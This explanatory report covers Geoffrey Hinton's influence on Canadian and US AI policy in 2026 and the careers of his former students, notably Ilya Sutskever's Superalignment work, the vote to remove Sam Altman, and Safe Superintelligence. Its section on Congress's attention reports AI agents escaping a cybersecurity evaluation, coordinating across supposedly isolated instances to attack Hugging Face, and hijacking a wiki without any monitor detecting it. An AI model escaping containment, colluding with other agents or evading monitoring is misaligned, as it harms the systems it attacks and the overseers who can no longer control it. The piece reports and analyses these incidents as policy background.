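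When Canada's government was about to release a new AI strategy, Senator Paulette Senior asked Hinton whether it had consulted him. "I wasn't really consulted," he said, but officials had offered him opportunities and he had been too busy to take them. He preferred to influence policy indirectly, through public opinion, and compared this to climate change. He said energy companies got their way until the public understood the problem, and he thought politicians would stand up to technology companies only when voters pressed them to. This is a reasonable theory of how he might change policy, but few American voters yet rank AI among the issues they care about most.

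Seven months later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). His idea partly resembles what Hinton asked for in February. But AI agents had broken into several companies' systems in the meantime, which was reason enough for a minister to propose such a board even without Hinton's request.

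### Bernie Sanders and the September briefing

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has made more visible use of Hinton than any other American legislator. In November 2025 the two held a public conversation at Georgetown University in Washington about what AI might do to jobs, wealth and human survival. Hinton lent scientific authority to a campaign Sanders had already begun. A month before the event, Sanders had published a staff report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A month after it, he called for a moratorium on new data centres.

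By August 2026 Sanders had a bill to pause AI development. On 16 September he brought Hinton to the Capitol for a private one-hour briefing, open to senators of both parties. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted this with the Senate's 2023 forums, where technology executives discussed which rules they could accept. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak at the briefing. Because it was closed, there is no public transcript like the one in Ottawa, and outsiders cannot check what the senators asked or how they reacted.

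Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, as Ma reported. He later told the Atlantic that the lawmakers had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. This is his own account, and he may have misjudged their reaction. The comparison gives legislators a specific model to copy, in which the developer bears the burden of proof and outside evaluators are involved. But it fits badly with his remark that regulation should be a steering wheel and not a brake, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market.

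Hinton's statements are hard to use in support of a bill because lawmakers could quote him for or against slowing AI. In October 2025, he and Bengio signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He later said in Ottawa, "I don't believe in slowing it down," and doubted that a slowdown was possible. By mid-September 2026, he was backing one, according to Wood (2026) in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. Someone could hold all three positions by wanting ordinary AI development to continue and superintelligence to wait.

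Hinton's doubts about shutdown powers were also awkward for supporters of those powers. In the week of the briefing, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and another Republican blocked it. In the House, Lieu, who had signed the Statement on AI Risk three years earlier, was promoting a "kill switch" bill. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reported that Hinton had told CNN a kill switch would not work in the long run.

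### What Congress did next

On the morning of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to pass anything before the November elections had almost gone. A week later, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The ban resembles one that Hinton and Bengio endorsed in 2025. But Sanders had organised the briefing himself, and a week is very little time to design a new agency, so he more likely invited Hinton to support a plan he already had than got the plan from Hinton.

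Other lawmakers had less drastic proposals. The broadest, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and override state laws on AI development for three years. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were also discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

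A bill from the Democrat Mark Warner came closest to Hinton's comparison with drugs. It would create a federal board with power to set enforceable standards, and would require developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. Cruz had been negotiating a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the same day that those talks had stalled. Both senators ruled out committee action before the election.

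President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had the most power over the outcome, and both rejected the warnings. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump had called the issue a "hoax" two days before the briefing, and that Johnson said the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated and companies "can self-regulate". While Cruz was blocking Warner's bill, Trump and Johnson were having lunch with Jensen Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other executives. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the result, a joint commitment that left each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Trump said the executives deserved trust "because they're outstanding people". The White House accepted their promise, although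 Hinton had asked for independent evaluators with legal force behind them.

### Was it Hinton who got Congress's attention?

Congress was alarmed before Hinton arrived. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months, and The Next Web reported that no monitoring system had detected it. Two outside researchers found the hijacking by searching the internet.

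Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then quit Anthropic and wrote in a viral post that neither company was taking the danger seriously. On 10 September, six days before Hinton's briefing, Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers were calling for new rules after an Anthropic researcher had gone public with fears of AI escaping human control. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), published the same day, described senators of both parties preparing a bill.

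Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, attributed the new concern to rogue AI incidents and to warnings from people building the models. Sanders's invitation to his colleagues cited Coxon's post as a reason to attend. The incidents and the insiders' warnings explain the timing much better than Hinton's influence does, because he had been giving much the same warning for more than three years. The insiders' statements also seem to have mattered separately from the attack, since the rush of calls for legislation came in September rather than July.

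Hinton's warnings may still have mattered. It is plausible that lawmakers found Coxon easier to believe after three years of hearing from a Nobel laureate that AI might escape control, but nobody has tested this. Hinton's independence from the AI companies was also useful to Sanders. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory rules based on practices it said it already followed.

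### The October letter

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. The signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, a few weeks after the White House had accepted some, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

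This letter is much more usable than the 2023 statement because a regulator could check whether a company had isolated a model or reported a breach. Nobody can check whether a government has made the risk of extinction a priority, as the earlier statement urged. The summer's incidents probably did more to bring about this change than Hinton or Bengio did. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that "we drafted this letter" after talking to people in AI and security, because models breaking containment during tests was a concern. Hinton and Bengio were two of hundreds of signatories, though headlines led with their names, and Constantin covered the letter in the same article as Hinton's quarrel with Huang.

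LeCun did not sign this letter either, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters four days before the letter that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Solomon was more receptive to an international body, but he had suggested his own version about two weeks before the scientists published theirs.

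## What have Hinton's former students done at the leading AI companies?

Hinton's former students have mostly built the technology he now fears. Ilya Sutskever, the most influential of them, also led a large safety project and voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive. But Sutskever was worried about powerful AI years before Hinton began warning the public, and several of Hinton's other students and colleagues think Hinton is wrong.

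### From Toronto to OpenAI

Sutskever was born in the Soviet Union, grew up in Israel and moved to Canada at 16. He sought Hinton out as an undergraduate in Toronto and stayed for a doctorate. He completed it in 2013 with a thesis on training neural networks that process sequences, such as sentences.

After AlexNet's success, Sutskever, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky formed DNNresearch, a company with three staff and no products. They auctioned it in December 2012, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, in effect to hire the three of them, according to Startup Daily's *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton pulls the pin with Google* (2023). The Chinese company Baidu was still willing to bid, but Hinton stopped the auction because he preferred to work at Google. His students insisted that he take 40% of the money and leave them 30% each. Krizhevsky left Google in 2017 and has largely stayed out of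 the debate about AI risk.

At Google, Sutskever helped invent a method for turning one sequence into another, which greatly improved machine translation. He left at the end of 2015 to co-found OpenAI, then a non-profit, and became its chief scientist. According to Fortune (2023), Elon Musk did much to persuade him. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Sutskever later testified he had turned down $6 million a year from Google.

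Sutskever wanted OpenAI to train bigger networks on bigger computers, an approach that led to the GPT models and ChatGPT. He still defended it in May 2026 while testifying in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him comparing the effect of more computing to "the difference between an ant and a cat". He said OpenAI had needed more money than donors would give, and that the consensus was to become a for-profit.

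### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike launched OpenAI's Superalignment team. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Companies do this partly by having people rate a model's answers, which stops working once the model is too capable for people to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligence. It planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and have that AI do most of the work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far.

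The team's best-known experiment used a weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the older GPT-2, including its mistakes. Copying those answers would have left GPT-4 at GPT-2's level, but with a method that reinforced its own confident answers, it usually scored between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This shows that a strong model can outperform a weak supervisor, though GPT-4 still performed well below its full ability. The experiment did not test a model that was trying to deceive its supervisor, which is closer to what Hinton fears.

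The Superalignment team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People who knew the team told Fortune that it never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. WIRED reported that in court two years later, Sutskever still called the team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term".

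### The vote to remove Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. On 20 November, Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in removing Altman (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

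In his testimony, Sutskever mainly complained that Altman misled executives and set them against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a 52-page document for the board about a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He connected this loosely to safety, saying that such conduct did not help a company reach any grand goal, including safe AI. Many people saw the dispute as a fight between safety and profit. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still describes it that way, with Sutskever trying to slow development and Altman in favour of making money.

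Other witnesses described a problem of trust. Helen Toner, another of the four, testified that Sutskever's concerns had been a starting point but that there was "no one single cause", as Click2Houston (2026) reported. Altman had told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and she testified that this was untrue, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. A chief executive who misleads colleagues about safety reviews is a safety problem, so the explanations based on trust and safety overlap. But the directors do not seem to have removed Altman because they thought OpenAI's technology was about to escape control.

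Sutskever said he reversed course because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. He also said the other directors were inexperienced and had rushed. While Altman was out, the remaining directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run it, an idea Sutskever said he was "not excited" about. He had an interest in how the trial made OpenAI look, since he owned about $7 billion of its shares and ran a competitor, but his evidence hurt both sides.

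Hinton brought up the episode on 8 October 2024, the day he won the Nobel Prize. He joined a University of Toronto press conference remotely from California and thanked his students, many of whom he said were cleverer than he was. He said he was particularly proud that "one of my students fired Sam Altman". Asked to explain, he said OpenAI had begun with a strong emphasis on safety, but Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profits.

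The remark shows what Hinton thought of Altman, but it is poor evidence about the vote because Hinton was not there. He said on a podcast in June 2025 that he had no inside information about OpenAI, and that Sutskever did not discuss it when the two had lunch in Toronto. Hinton knew Sutskever well and thought his concern about safety was genuine, so he believed that was why Sutskever had left. He may be right, but Sutskever said in a deposition quoted by CTech that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

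### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded the new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, a goal the founders called "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map" (Fortune, 2024). They hoped that without products to ship, commercial pressure would not distract them.

By July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion at a valuation of $32 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI that month and agreed to supply systems that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but Verdict noted that Bloomberg had put it at $5 billion. SSI's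 premise is that superintelligence is coming and could be unsafe, yet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said two months after the investment that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

In late August, Globes reported that SSI had more than 50 employees, that its investors were thought to be pressing for a product, and that one investor expected its first model within days. SSI seems to have released nothing by early December, so outsiders cannot judge whether its methods are safer than anyone else's.

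Sutskever discussed AI risk most fully in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "The whole problem is the power," he said. He expected AI companies to become much more "paranoid" about safety once their systems felt powerful, and thought capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help, though he did not know how to do it. He wanted companies to build AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier than making it care about people alone, because the AI would be sentient itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs, so such a system might not put people first. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion.

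Sutskever had also changed his mind and come to favour releasing AI gradually. He argued that companies have to show people a powerful AI because people find it hard to imagine one, and he said this might alter SSI's plans. The argument is reasonable, but it also leads SSI back towards selling products, which the company had promised to put off.

Sutskever wants to build something very close to what frightened Hinton. He described a system that would start like an eager 15-year-old and learn each job after release. Patel pointed out that if many copies worked in different jobs and pooled what they learned, the result would be superintelligent even without a redesign. Sutskever did not dispute this and replied that very rapid economic growth was possible. In 2023, Hinton had given this ability to share learning between copies as a main reason for his alarm. A system that keeps learning is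 also harder to test, since after a month of work it may no longer behave as it did in the laboratory.

### Other students and colleagues

News stories sometimes call anyone who worked with Hinton his student, including postdoctoral researchers. Volodymyr Mnih took his doctorate under Hinton, then joined DeepMind and led the work on a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, shortly before Google bought the company in 2014. Alex Graves took his doctorate under Jürgen Schmidhuber and was then a postdoc with Hinton. At DeepMind, he helped develop neural networks with a memory they can write to. Zoubin Ghahramani, also a former postdoc of Hinton's, became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. None of the three is prominent in the public debate about whether AI could cause human extinction.

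Jimmy Ba, one of Hinton's doctoral students, co-invented Adam, a procedure for adjusting a network's connections. Engineers have used it to train a large share of modern AI models. Ba co-founded Musk's company xAI in 2023 and left in February 2026. In his farewell message he predicted that AI would probably be improving itself within a year, and he seemed more excited than afraid.

Nick Frosst worked with Hinton at Google's laboratory in Toronto but was never his doctoral student. He co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and has said he does not share Hinton's fear of extinction. His co-founder Aidan Gomez, who also spent time in Hinton's group at Google, told the Guardian in 2023 that debate about doomsday distracts from more immediate harms. Hinton was an early investor in Cohere.

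Researchers who trained with Hinton disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun, once a postdoc in Hinton's group, rejects that risk. Ilya Sutskever shares Hinton's concern and signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023. David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor who was Hinton's colleague rather than his student, also signed it and later led a safety team at Anthropic.

### Did Hinton's concern spread through his students?

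Hinton's students probably did not learn to worry about AI from him and take that worry into the companies. When Sutskever, Krizhevsky and Mnih were in Toronto, Hinton thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as he told the New York Times in 2023. In 2015 a New Yorker reporter heard him say that political systems would use such AI to terrorise people, and that he carried on with his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". But he did not expect AI of this kind before 2070, and he was not warning the public or organising his laboratory around the danger.

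Sutskever voiced concern in public sooner. In 2017 he and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, wrote to Musk that the company must not be set up so that one person could become a dictator by controlling advanced AI. In *iHuman*, a documentary released in 2019, he said that a powerful AI might treat people the way people treat animals when they build a motorway, without hating them or asking their permission. Hinton's public change of mind came about four years later.

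Superalignment may not have been a response to Hinton's departure from Google, although it began two months later. Sutskever had already discussed how hard it would be to align superhuman AI in an interview with Patel, which a copy titled *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023) dates to 27 March, five weeks before Hinton resigned. OpenAI also had an alignment team before then, and its founders had talked about dangerous AI from the start, so Sutskever could easily have picked up his concern from Musk or his own colleagues.

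Sutskever may also have influenced Hinton. In October 2023 Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that his "gold standard" was a machine that looks on people as parents look on their children. In 2025 Hinton began to argue publicly that AI needs maternal instincts. The two may have arrived at the idea separately. They had known each other for about twenty years, and the public dates don't show what they discussed in private.

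Even if Hinton had shaped Sutskever's views, he would not have gained much influence over OpenAI. Sutskever was chief scientist and sat on the board, but he could not keep Altman out for even a week because employees and Microsoft wanted Altman back. Hinton had no formal power there. Cohere's founders know Hinton's argument well but went on building language models.

### Did they speed up what he fears?

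The evidence that Hinton's students sped up AI is much stronger. Their contributions, from AlexNet and machine translation to the GPT models, are documented in papers and products, and draw on skills Hinton taught them. Sutskever also led the research behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He was working on safety by 2023, but by then he had been making AI more capable for over a decade. SSI, which he founded to make superintelligence safe, is also trying to build it.

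It is unclear how much Hinton's former students sped up AI development. Hinton consoles himself that somebody else would have done his work, plausibly so, because graphics chips and huge collections of images were already available in 2012 and other groups were training neural networks. In 2017, a team of eight at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The team included Gomez, then an intern, but none of Hinton's doctoral students. Without the Toronto group, the same systems would probably have arrived, perhaps a few years later. By Hinton's account, those years would have been useful, since he thinks researchers have not yet found a way to control such systems and may have little time left to find one.
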